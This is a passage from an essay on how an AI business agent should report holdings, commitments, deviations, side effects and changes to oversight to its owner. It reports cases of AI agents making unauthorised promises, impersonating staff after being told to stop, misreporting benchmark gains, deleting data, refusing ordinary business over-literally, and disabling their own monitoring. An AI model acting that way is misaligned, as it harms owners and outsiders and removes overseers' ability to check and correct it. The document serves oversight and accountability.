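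A list of closing balances can also leave out what happened during the period. Lehman Brothers used short-term deals to take about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of each of the first two quarters of 2008, according to the bankruptcy examiner Anton Valukas, and the assets returned soon afterwards. The purchasing agent could similarly borrow $25,000 in week three and repay it in week twelve, without meaning to hide anything, and the closing balance would be the same as if it had never borrowed. The report should therefore give the movements as well as the balances and, for borrowing, the highest amount the agent owed during the period.

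### Taking things back

For each holding, the report should explain how the agent got it, on what authority, whether the agent still needs it, and how the owner can withdraw it. An owner who knows only that the agent has eight accounts can't tell which ones to close.

Developers seem to neglect recovery, meaning how to stop, reverse or repair an action, at least in what they publish. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public research papers, manuals and other documents about agents. The way agents use tools was clearly visible in 40 of them, the records agents leave behind in 37, and recovery in only two. The sample wasn't representative, and companies may have recovery procedures they don't publish, but a furniture maker who rents an agent has little beyond the public documents to go on.

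Shi and DiFranzo want each action to stay linked to the permission that allowed it. A report can do this with a one-line entry such as "marketplace account, opened in week five under the power to buy materials." If the agent can't name a permission for an action, either the mandate has a gap or the agent has breached it.

The withdrawal instructions have to work without the agent's help. If the agent registered an account with an email address that only it can read, the owner can't reset the password after switching the agent off. The report should include a means of access that the owner controls, but never the passwords themselves. Copies of data are harder to take back. Closing a marketplace account does not necessarily delete the delivery addresses that the agent uploaded, so the agent may have to report that the owner can ask for deletion but cannot confirm it.

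### Promises that cost nothing at first

An agent can still make promises when its owner restricts its payments, which is a common way to try to control it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop in the company's offices run by an agent called Claudius. In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay for anything, so it had to go through a human before each purchase. But Claudius could still talk to customers and make them promises.

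One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius's boss, an agent named Seymour Cash, was enthusiastic and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, which it described as a $260 baseline. If onions then cost more, the shop would pay the difference. The deal collapsed when another employee mentioned a 1958 law that bans onion futures. Reporting the commitment as $260 would have been wrong, because the shop would have owed $400 if onions reached $1.65 a pound, and the draft set no upper limit. An entry for a commitment should therefore give the largest possible exposure, or state that there is no maximum.

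Claudius also began negotiating to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to make that offer. Cash reduced the number of discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Store credit is easy to miss because the shop's bank balance doesn't fall when it grants the credit, and the cost comes later, when the customer takes the goods. In the first phase, Anthropic had found that customers could talk Claudius into discount codes and that other people then used those discounts to get their own quoted prices lowered, so a discount promised to one customer could lower prices for an unknown number of others.

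The models in the second phase were Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, which are now old, and Anthropic's staff were deliberately trying to trick them, so their agreeing to the onions doesn't show that a current model would. But in December 2026 Gemini 4 Neon was promising customers things it didn't have, so the problem hasn't gone away. GPT-6.2 Astra had the opposite problem. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and Faisal reports that it read the rule about delivering within 24 hours so literally that it turned away paying customers.

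Larger commitments can last for years. Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Good Morning America reported that the shop had sold $2,000 of goods after spending about $15,000 on stock. Its three-year lease costs around $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in all, far more than the shop had earned or spent on stock. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reported that Luna claimed to have signed this lease, although the law required a human notary. A commitments list should include the signer's name, and the owner should see the signed copy, since an agent can be wrong about its own part in a deal.

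Luna's public account, *On Running a Real Business*, mentions that after 13 days Luna had "secured consignment deals" with local artists. Goods on consignment belong to the artist until they sell, but on the shelf they look like the shop's own stock. Luna's holdings list should therefore mark them as the artists' property, and its list of promises should include when each artist gets paid.

An agent can also lose track of what it has promised. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the policy it had written itself. Staff may plan around a written policy as a supplier plans around an order, so the policy belongs on the list even though no money changes hands. Deadlines and exclusivity terms belong there for much the same reason. If the furniture maker's 12-month contract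 also bars it from buying that grade of timber elsewhere, the owner couldn't go back to the old supplier, and no invoice would show the restriction.

Nor does a list sorted by dollar value find everything. The agents in Project Deal closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, without asking their owners to approve any of them. One offered another employee a free day with its owner's dog, which is a commitment worth $0 that most dog owners would want to hear about. (Both owners went along with it.)

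When a deal has a price, the owner needs something to compare it with. Anthropic ran several versions of the market in parallel, with agents based on a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger model sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker one sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost identically for fairness, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale whose midpoint, 4, meant fair. They could see what their agents had agreed to, but they couldn't tell from the price alone that a better one had been available. For large contracts, a purchasing agent could add the next-best quote to its report.

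### Whether a promise binds the principal

The owner can ignore a promise that doesn't bind the firm. Under American law, whether a human agent's promise binds the principal depends on two kinds of authority. An agent has *actual authority* when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has told it or otherwise conveyed, that the principal wants it to act. It has *apparent authority* when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal.

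Actual authority is hard to determine when the mandate is short. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, and asks whether the agent may use any platform or has unstated limits. The furniture maker's mandate is also unclear, because it lets the agent buy materials for three months but doesn't mention the length of contracts. A reasonable buyer hired for three months would probably hesitate before committing the firm for twelve, although an agent could argue that long contracts are a normal way to get low prices.

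The timber supplier knows none of this. If the owner gave the agent a company email address and paid for its earlier orders without complaint, the supplier can reasonably believe the agent is authorized to buy for the firm, and the contract probably binds the firm through apparent authority. The agent's own assurances would not be enough to create that authority, so the lender's position is weaker. Buying timber looks routine for a furniture firm, but a lender who has only the agent's word that it may borrow has little to rely on.

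Strictly, these rules are about people. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent. American law on electronic contracts starts from the same idea. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about their actions or the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, nobody can deny a contract's validity solely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

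So the owner can't escape the 12-month contract just because no human at the firm read it. It is less clear whether the owner can escape by showing that the agent broke its instructions, because the statutes leave attribution to other law. If courts treat the agent as a mere tool, the firm might be bound more often than it would be by a disobedient employee, since a tool has no authority to exceed. If they borrow the rules for human agents, the outcome will depend on what the supplier could reasonably believe about the agent's authority. Neither approach fits a program that negotiates its own terms well, because the drafters in 1999 were mainly thinking of ordering systems that followed fixed rules.

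The model law also has a rule about errors, but it won't help the furniture maker much. It protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and gets no chance to correct it. A firm whose own agent orders 1,000 boards instead of 100 must rely on the general law of mistake, under which it has a much better chance of relief if the seller should have noticed the error.

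An agent can create a liability without making a contract. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. It also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow refunds after the trip. Moffatt flew and then applied, but Air Canada refused the refund. The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but still wouldn't pay.

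The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers didn't have to check one page against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given false information to someone who reasonably relied on it and lost money. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

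The tribunal didn't need to ask whether anyone had authorised the chatbot to promise refunds. Its decision binds no other court, and the sum was small, but an airline could owe similar sums to many passengers. An agent's report should therefore include statements that outsiders are likely to act on, such as a delivery estimate that a customer is planning around, even if they were not intended as promises.

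The status report should also record the name under which the agent made each promise, because the people whose names it used would want to know what it said. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café agent Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing authority in the names of Andon Labs employees, expecting a faster reply. After being told to stop, Mona did it again under another employee's name.

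### What renewal does to an unauthorised promise

Renewal can change who is bound. Under the Restatement, a principal can *ratify* an unauthorised contract by approving it afterwards, and conduct can count as approval. If the owner reads about the 12-month contract, renews the mandate and keeps accepting timber, the supplier can argue that the firm is now bound, even if it wasn't before.

An owner is safer knowing about the contract, even though ignorance of the material facts normally prevents ratification. Ignorance is no defence against apparent authority, and an owner who hears about the contract in the first week can object while the supplier can still sell the timber to someone else. The knowledge requirement also protects only principals who didn't realise that they lacked some of the facts. An owner who knows that a two-line report must be leaving things out, and renews anyway, may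 have accepted the risk.

When the owner ends the mandate, the agent's actual authority stops, but its apparent authority lasts for as long as outsiders can reasonably believe it still acts for the firm. A supplier who has taken the agent's orders for three months has no reason to doubt the next one. The owner has to tell these people that the agent no longer acts for the firm, and can use the report's list of counterparties to identify them.

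### Grading the uncertain ones

Some commitments will certainly cost a known amount. Others depend on events, such as whether a supplier sues. Accountants call these *contingent liabilities* and sort them by likelihood. Under American accounting rules, a loss is "probable" if it is likely to happen, "remote" if the chance is slight, and "reasonably possible" if it falls in between. A company deducts a probable loss from its profits if it can reasonably estimate the amount. It describes a reasonably possible loss in the notes to its accounts, and it can usually leave out a remote one.

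These grades would suit a status report because they are quick to read and force the agent to commit itself. The agent should also write the percentage next to the word, because accountants differ on what the words mean. The international accounting rules define "probable" as more likely than not, while American accountants usually expect something well above 50%. The 60% chance that a marketplace will add a $500 fee is therefore "probable" under the international rules, but an American accountant might call it only "possible".

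Copying the accountants' treatment of remote losses would be riskier, because the 5% chance of losing the import licence would often count as remote. American rules already require companies to disclose guarantees, such as a promise to repay someone else's loan, even when the chance of having to pay is remote. An agent should likewise disclose any large possible loss, however remote.

Two other accounting practices would mislead the owner. If a probable loss could be anywhere between $2,000 and $8,000 and no figure is more likely than another, a company following American rules deducts $2,000. Someone deciding whether to renew needs to see the $8,000 as well. An ordinary balance sheet also generally leaves out a signed contract that neither side has yet carried out, because the firm doesn't owe for timber until it arrives. A status report that did the same would omit most of the $90,000.

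### The furniture maker's two lists

Suppose the agent has bought $20,000 of timber under the 12-month contract so far, so that $70,000 remains. It has drawn nothing on the credit line. It has also placed $15,000 of orders with other suppliers that it hasn't yet paid for. The holdings part of its report could then read:

| Holding | How obtained, and on what authority | Still needed? | How to withdraw it |
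|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 unspent, including $15,000 set aside for orders | Budget in the mandate | Yes | Lower the limit at the bank |
| $25,000 credit line, undrawn | Agent applied; mandate doesn't mention borrowing | No | Owner closes it with the lender |
| Computing, $1,900 this quarter | Included in the vendor's service and billed separately | Yes | Cancel the service |
| Two marketplace accounts | Agent opened them under the power to buy materials | One is; the other has been idle since week 8 | Reset the passwords through the firm's own email, then close |
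| Login at the dropped supplier | Owner supplied it at the start, with five others still in use | No | Ask the supplier to close it |
| Delivery addresses stored on both marketplaces | Agent uploaded them to place orders | On one | Ask for deletion; no way to confirm it |
| One sub-agent that tracks deliveries | Agent created it; mandate is silent | Until the last order arrives | Vendor's control panel |
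| Four scheduled jobs, one of which reorders glue every month | Agent created them under the power to buy materials | Three are | Vendor's control panel |

The commitments need different columns:

| Counterparty and promise | Due | Largest exposure | Cost of exit | Chance of a loss | Does it bind the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New timber supplier: buy $70,000 more | Within 9½ months | $70,000 | $14,000 | Possible (30%), if the firm needs less timber | Probably, through apparent authority |
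| Other suppliers: pay for orders placed | Within 30 days | $15,000 | Up to $3,000 | Remote (2%) | Yes |
| Lender: repay anything drawn | Monthly | $25,000 plus interest | $0 while undrawn | Remote (1%) | Unclear; the owner never signed |
| Dropped supplier: 60 days' notice, which the agent did not give | Already overdue | $8,000 | Depends on a settlement | Possible (25%) | Yes, under the firm's old agreement |
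| Marketplace: pay a new fee if it adds one | Next quarter | $500 | $0 if the owner closes the account first | Probable (60%) | Yes, under the site's terms |

The agent should also report that it searched its sent messages and signed documents for unpaid refunds and promises of exclusivity and found none. Any harm that dropping the old supplier caused to people who have no agreement with the firm belongs under side effects, and the agent's budget request for next quarter belongs under its plans.

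The tables show that outstanding orders reduce the $40,000 left in the budget to $25,000. If the timber purchases are spread evenly, about $22,000 of them fall in the next three months, whether or not the owner renews. An owner who wants to end the mandate can compare paying $14,000 to leave the contract with taking the timber and finding someone else to manage the deliveries. The credit line is an easier decision because closing it costs nothing if the agent hasn't used it.

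## Departures from the plan and side effects

The lists of holdings and commitments show the owner what the agent has and owes, but not whether it did what the owner asked. An owner could read both lists, find an $8,000 claim from a former supplier, and take it for an ordinary business dispute.

So the status report also has to cover deviations and side effects. Deviations are departures from the goal, method, limits or standards agreed in the mandate. Side effects are changes the agent causes beyond its goal. One action can be both. Dropping the supplier broke the owner's rule about asking first, and another firm lost its orders as a result.

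### What can change

| What changed | How it could happen at the furniture firm |
|---|---|
| The goal | The agent pursues the lowest price per board, although the owner asked for lower costs overall |
| The method | It buys timber on a 12-month contract instead of order by order |
| The scope | It borrows money, although its job is to buy materials |
| A limit | It drops a supplier without asking |
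| The standard of success | It counts every board delivered, although the firm used to count only boards that passed inspection |

The owner may hear about the loan or the supplier even if the agent doesn't report them, because lenders send statements and dropped suppliers complain. A change in the standard is much harder to notice, because the agent calculates its headline figure under the new standard and the figure stays good.

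Suppose the firm used to pay $10.00 for each board of this grade that passed inspection. The agent now pays $8.90 for each board delivered, which it reports as a saving of 11%. If one board in 25 is unusable, each usable board costs about $9.27. The saving is then 7.3%, and the agent has missed its 10% target.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) give several examples from research work in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* They ran the coding agent Codex on five tasks adapted from publicly documented problems, once with a review tool they had built and once without. In one task, Codex had to improve a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Without the tool, Codex reported a rise from 86 to 90 correct answers out of 120. But it had trained the better version on 80 extra examples, 8 of which were altered copies of test items. With the tool, Codex traced where the examples came from,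 told the user and kept the old version.

In another task, Codex reported that a connection to an outside service had passed all four checks, but the program had reused a stored answer and never contacted the service. In a third, Codex recommended one training method over another because the first scored 215 out of 240 and the second scored 205. Codex had tried 167 settings for the first method and one for the second.

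All of these figures were accurate. Five pairs of runs can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that an agent should state, next to its headline figure, how it measured the figure and whether it measured the same way at the start.

### What an entry should contain

An owner can act on a deviation from the plan if its entry in the report states what the two sides agreed, what the agent did and why, who approved it, and whether anyone can undo it.

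| Agreed | Done | Why | Approved by | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before dropping a supplier | Dropped one in week 3 and cancelled its standing order | The new supplier was cheaper | Nobody | Perhaps; the old supplier would have to agree |
| Inspect all timber (the firm's practice; mandate silent) | Stopped inspecting one grade in week 5 | To save fees and time | Nobody | Inspections can restart, but some boards are already in furniture that customers own |
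| Buy materials | Opened a $25,000 credit line | To cover large orders late in the month | Nobody | Yes, at no cost while undrawn |

The reason for a departure should come from a note the agent made at the time, because an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning can still produce a plausible explanation three months later. Reports can also drift back towards a plan the agent has abandoned. The approval column should name a person. Another agent's consent isn't enough, as the onion contract showed when Claudius's boss, also an agent, was enthusiastic about it.

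### Adaptation and breach

If the usual glue is out of stock and the agent buys a similar brand at a similar price, it has adapted sensibly. It commits a breach when it crosses a limit the owner set or uses a power the owner never gave it, whether or not the action turns out well. If the old supplier had gone bankrupt while the owner was unreachable, replacing it without asking might have been right, but it would still have been a breach.

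The owner needs to know about breaches because they show how far instructions constrain the agent. An agent that ignores one rule when that saves money may later ignore another even when there is no saving.

The reasons for reporting adaptations are less obvious. Renewal can turn a one-off improvisation into a standing practice, and the agent may not understand everything its adaptation changed. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, Codex was comparing a new search method with an old one when a Windows permission error stopped the program. Codex switched to a backup way of running the comparison and disclosed the switch, but didn't notice that the backup generated random numbers differently, so the two methods were no longer tested under the same conditions. With the review tool, Codex found the problem and reran the comparison. The new method did even better than before, so the undisclosed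 difference hadn't made it look better than it was.

It also matters when an agent discloses its assumptions. Another task asked for the best configuration of a classifier without defining "best". Codex picked the one that raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, although the share of positive cases caught fell from 100% to 33%. It explained in its final message, after delivering the configuration, that it had taken "best" to mean most accurate. When the review tool made Codex ask first, the user also chose accuracy. The outcome was the same, but without the review tool Codex had made the choice for the user.

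Sun and colleagues sort decisions mainly by consequence. An agent *must disclose* a decision that violates an explicit constraint, changes the meaning of the task, risks substantial rework or would probably change the user's mind. A decision is *worth disclosing* if it is lower-risk and easy to revise but still affects something like cost or quality. A status report could describe each decision of the first type and put those of the second type in a short list. People will disagree about borderline cases. When a model drafted these labels for 100 decisions, human reviewers changed 25 of the labels.

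### How well models find these decisions

The 100 decisions come from AgentMonBench, a benchmark that Sun and colleagues released in October 2026. It tests monitors, models that read another agent's work and point out what the user should check. It has three parts, each with 100 software tasks.

*SpecGAP* covers unstated requirements. Sun and colleagues took finished programs with detailed task documents and deleted 484 conditions from the documents, four or five from most of them. One was a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which can reverse a ranking. They checked that the remaining text didn't reveal the deleted conditions, and they didn't change the programs. A monitor with the shortened document has to find the missing rules, which look like choices that somebody made without asking.

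*SilentSwap* leaves the document complete and changes the program. Sun and colleagues replaced five documented behaviours in each program with plausible alternatives, such as marking an answer correct if its meaning is similar when the document requires an exact match. They kept a swap only if the program still passed all its existing tests and failed a new test written for that behaviour. They then combined the five swaps and confirmed that each new test was affected only by its own swap. This part is the closest to the skipped timber inspections, because the program still passes every check the user already has.

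*FeedbackTrace* uses real conversations between programmers and coding agents. Sun and colleagues found where users objected, traced each objection to the decision behind it, and cut the record off just before the user spoke. From that record, a monitor must name the decision and cite the evidence for it. In one case, the agent's clean-up endangered saved data that the user wanted to keep.

Two people reviewed the answer keys independently and agreed on 92% to 94% of the items, depending on the part.

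Sun and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Each model worked once from the raw material and once from an "evidence graph", in which an ordinary program had grouped related requests, actions and results. These are the lowest and highest scores among the eight, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | Raw material | Evidence graph |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: find the unstated requirements | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
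| SpecGAP: locate the code behind them | 0.17–0.50 | 0.36–0.60 |
| SilentSwap: describe the changes | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| SilentSwap: locate the changed code | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace: name the decision | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace: cite at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

Descriptions of changes were graded more strictly than the scores suggest, since a model got full credit only for describing all five swaps in a program and no credit for three or fewer. Strict grading doesn't explain the low scores on FeedbackTrace, where the best model scored only about 0.5 even though the models were told that every record contained a decision the user should confirm.

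Better access to the evidence would not have fixed most of this. Sun and colleagues traced the failures of three models and found that in every FeedbackTrace failure, the model had received the relevant events but failed to recognise what mattered. Working from raw records, the same three models cited correct evidence in 67% of the shortest third of cases but 42% of the longest third. A purchasing agent's three-month log would probably be longer than nearly all of these cases.

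A monitor can also find more decisions by flagging almost everything. In a separate test, half the records contained a decision that warranted disclosure. On FeedbackTrace records, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm for 90% of those with such a decision and 88% of those without one, so its alarms were almost no help in telling them apart. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 raised alarms for 46% and 36%. The evidence graph improved those rates to 54% and 16%.

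The models might do better with more thinking time, because Sun and colleagues ran them with extended reasoning off or set low. But FeedbackTrace contains only decisions that users noticed and objected to, and users tend to miss a changed standard of success. I expect an agent that records each deviation immediately to do better than any monitor that searches for it three months later, though AgentMonBench doesn't test that.

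### Side effects need a baseline

An agent can reach its goal and still do things nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports how often 11 models changed an email, calendar or support ticket without the user's authorisation across 201 office tasks. For example, a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on the internal ticket. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with an ambiguous request, even though the models were told to ask when in doubt.

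*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Leading coding agents completed 95% of their tasks, but only 37% without causing a particular harm, such as emptying a file that the user only wanted to copy from. The benchmark consists of tasks on which other agents had already caused the harm, so its results don't show how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

Comparing an agent's actions with its permissions is a practical way to count side effects, but it misses some. A permitted order can have unwanted consequences, and cancelled inspections can do damage even if the agent stayed within its permissions. A fuller list has to compare the world as it is with the *baseline*, the world as it would otherwise have been. There is more than one way to define that baseline.

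Researchers ran into this problem in the late 2010s, when they tried to train agents to leave their surroundings alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward = task reward − β × distance from the baseline

The number β sets how much side effects matter compared with the task. Each of the three baselines tried in small simulated worlds had a fault.

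The first was the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. Comparing against it counts changes made by others as the agent's. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carried a dish to a hungry customer. If the customer had eaten it, the world could never have returned to its starting state, so the agent learned to take the dish off the belt.

The second was *inaction*, the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything. The agent no longer interfered with the customer's meal, but it undid its own work in another task, where it earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a side effect, and the agent put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

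The third, *stepwise inaction*, compares the result of each step with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from then on. The agent no longer gains by breaking the vase it saved. However, comparing only the immediate results misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already has it on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore projected both versions of the world forward before comparing them.

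They also had to define distance from the baseline. If the measure is only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, breaking a hundred vases counts as no worse than breaking one. Their alternative, *relative reachability*, measures how much the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world has fallen, on average.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this into *attainable utility preservation*. They gave the agent a set of extra goals and penalised any action that changed how well it could pursue them:

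penalty = the sum, over the extra goals, of |value after acting − value after doing nothing|

The goals could be random, and five were enough in their simple worlds. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that disables its off-switch loses no abilities, so a measure that counts only losses would not detect this. The method was hard to compute and had no guarantees. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts it to language-model agents by replacing the extra goals with scores from overseers.

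For the furniture maker, what appears on the list depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose that without the agent, the office manager would have kept buying as before.

| Change | Against the start | Against no agent | Against doing nothing from that step on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glue maker went out of business | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| The dropped supplier lost its standing order | Listed | Listed | Listed |
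| The agent placed a rush order in week 4 and cancelled it in week 5 | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| The dropped supplier would have given the firm a loyalty discount in week 10 | Not listed | Listed | Only if the agent looks ahead |
| Tables made from uninspected boards will crack next year | Not listed | Only if the agent looks ahead | Only if the agent looks ahead |

The middle column depends heavily on the assumption about the office manager. If nobody would have bought anything without the agent, the workshop would have stood idle, and every board in the yard is an effect of the agent.

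I think the starting state is the best baseline for a status report to begin with, despite the sushi problem. The owner can check it against old invoices and stock lists, whereas the other two baselines are the agent's guesses about what would have happened otherwise. The agent can then mark each change as its own doing, someone else's or unclear, and separately list any cancelled actions, lost opportunities and delayed effects it knows of. The sushi problem arose because the agent received a penalty for every change. A report carries no automatic penalty, but an owner who reacts badly to long lists could create one.

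The list should include gains as well as losses. A list of losses alone would leave out the credit line, because the firm has lost nothing by it.

### Effects that nobody can undo

Irreversible effects need their own heading because the owner can only limit the damage and prevent a repeat. With most other entries, the owner can decide whether to undo what the agent did.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes. Most of them have a counterpart at the furniture firm:

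| Class | At the furniture firm |
|---|---|
| No effect | Comparing prices |
| Restorable | Editing the firm's private stock list, with a saved copy |
| Compensable at a known cost | Signing the 12-month contract, which costs $14,000 to leave |
| Hard to recover | Dropping the supplier, which may refuse to come back |
| Irreversible | Showing customers' delivery addresses to a marketplace |

An action is restorable only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the principal can put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The addresses fail the last condition because the marketplace's staff have already seen them, and deleting them doesn't change that.

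Undoing an action can also cause new damage. Whenever Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that a colleague had since edited, the colleague's work disappeared. If the office manager has corrected the stock list since the agent changed it, restoring the old copy would erase those corrections along with the agent's changes. Shi and DiFranzo therefore want developers to describe an undo by its consequences rather than its command. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface built on the same principle. Before a user rolls anything back, the interface marks the effects it cannot automatically reverse.

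The classes still require judgment. Sufi used AI to help rate 148 software tools, and only about half the ratings matched those already in the project's registry. In most of the other cases, Sufi chose a more cautious class. An agent that is unsure should also choose the more cautious class.

Agents rarely seem to notice when they take unsafe actions. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, audited 2,518 runs and found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. When one agent ran out of disk space, it deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the run still counted as a success. A keyword search of the records would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

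Sixty-five is a small number for so many runs, and the two AI judges behind the audit differed most on this question. But if agents don't recognise these actions when they take them, a general instruction to report anything serious won't get many of them reported. A mandatory heading might work better, because the agent must either list something or say that it found nothing and describe what it checked, such as every deletion, payment and message sent outside the firm. For the most serious actions, even a perfect report comes too late, so the mandate should require the agent to ask first.

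### Effects on outsiders

In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, about half of the runs with unauthorised changes had effects visible to people outside the workspace. These people don't read the status report and have no say in the renewal, and the owner may never hear from them.

This heading covers effects on people to whom the agent promised nothing, such as the strangers who received invoices from Bottleneck Labs' Qwen agent. At the furniture firm, they might be neighbours woken at five in the morning by the new supplier's lorries, or a driver who lost a weekly run when the agent dropped the old supplier. Promises to outsiders belong on the commitments list.

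An agent that weighs facts only by their cost to the firm would not report that early deliveries wake the neighbours until one of them complained to the council. I think that would be a mistake, because reasonable people don't want to save money by waking their neighbours. Many would ask for later deliveries even if nobody could force them to.

The entry should record who is affected, whether they know an agent was responsible, and how they can object. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each action an identifier that an affected person can cite, so a customer can get a record corrected without access to an employee's software. For a small firm, a phone number and an order number would be enough.

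### Changes to how the owner watches or stops the agent

Suppose the bank emails the owner whenever the agent spends more than $5,000, and the agent tidies the inbox by setting up a filter that moves these alerts to a folder the owner never opens. No money is missing, and the owner could reverse the change in a minute. By the tests so far, the agent might not need to report the filter.

I think an agent should report every change to the alerts, logs and inspections its owner relies on, however small or well meant, because the owner uses them to check everything else in the report. An agent that leaves out a change such as a filter because it seems harmless is asking the owner to trust its judgment about how closely the owner needs to watch it. The owner can't check that judgment, because the means of checking is what changed.

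Agents have already interfered with their own monitoring. One of the agents in Rahman and colleagues' audit killed the process that was recording its session, and its run still counted as a success. OpenAI disclosed two such incidents in October 2026, including the removal of its safety monitor, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Long-running agents change passwords, archive records and adjust notifications all the time, so the rule could clutter reports. To limit this, routine changes that the owner has already approved can share one line with a total, such as "archived completed tasks nightly, as agreed; all records still available". Anything that reduces, delays or redirects what the owner sees, or makes the agent harder to stop, should have its own entry. So should changes that seem to improve oversight, because an agent that moves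 the alerts to a better system has also chosen what the new system shows. The owner doesn't have to treat a reported change as decisive, so the rule is consistent with the U.S. Supreme Court's warning in *Basic* against treating any one kind of fact as always decisive.

A more serious objection is that an agent that weakens its oversight on purpose will not report it. No reporting rule can fix this, so the owner needs an execution log that the agent cannot edit and a way to stop it that doesn't rely on the agent. The rule is still useful for agents that mean well, like the one with the filter. It also makes dishonesty easier to act on, because if the agent writes "no changes to alerts, logs, inspections or the off-switch" and the log shows otherwise, the owner doesn't have to argue about whether the change was important.

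The timber inspections also belong under this heading. Besides being a quality standard, they were the owner's only way to check the new supplier's timber without relying on the agent.

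## Unfinished work, open risks and plans for the next period

Renewal decides who buys the firm's materials for the next three months. The $160,000 that the purchasing agent spent last quarter is gone either way, so the agent's 11% saving matters mostly as evidence of what it will save next. That evidence is weak if most of the saving came from switching to the cheapest supplier, which the agent can do only once. An agent that saved 5% by haggling over every order might be better to keep.

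The owner can check last quarter's spending against a bank statement, but can't check a forecast until the quarter it covers is over, which is too late for this renewal. The forward-looking part of the report must therefore give the basis for each forecast and start from an accurate account of where the work stands.

### Where the work stands

Agents are bad at giving that account. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) added one requirement to τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer. The agent had to end every message to the customer with a tag naming the stage of the task: gathering information, about to act, changes made but task unfinished, or complete. To find the correct tag, they replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulated system and checked its state.

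Eleven models attempted the full set of telecom tasks. Four usually left the tag out. Among the seven that nearly always included it, most were least accurate in the middle of a task, and most of their mid-task errors named a stage the task had already left. The newer models did better in the middle and worse at the end, as four generations of OpenAI models show:

| Model | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
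|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48.1% |

(The last two rows ignore a formatting error that would otherwise have made many of the tags unreadable.)

When GPT-6 Astra misreported its stage after a task was complete, it always gave an earlier stage. Except in tasks that ended with a transfer to a human, it reported completion only after the customer had indicated that the problem was fixed. That caution is defensible, since a customer may have information the system lacks. But it could lead an owner to extend a mandate to finish work that is already done.

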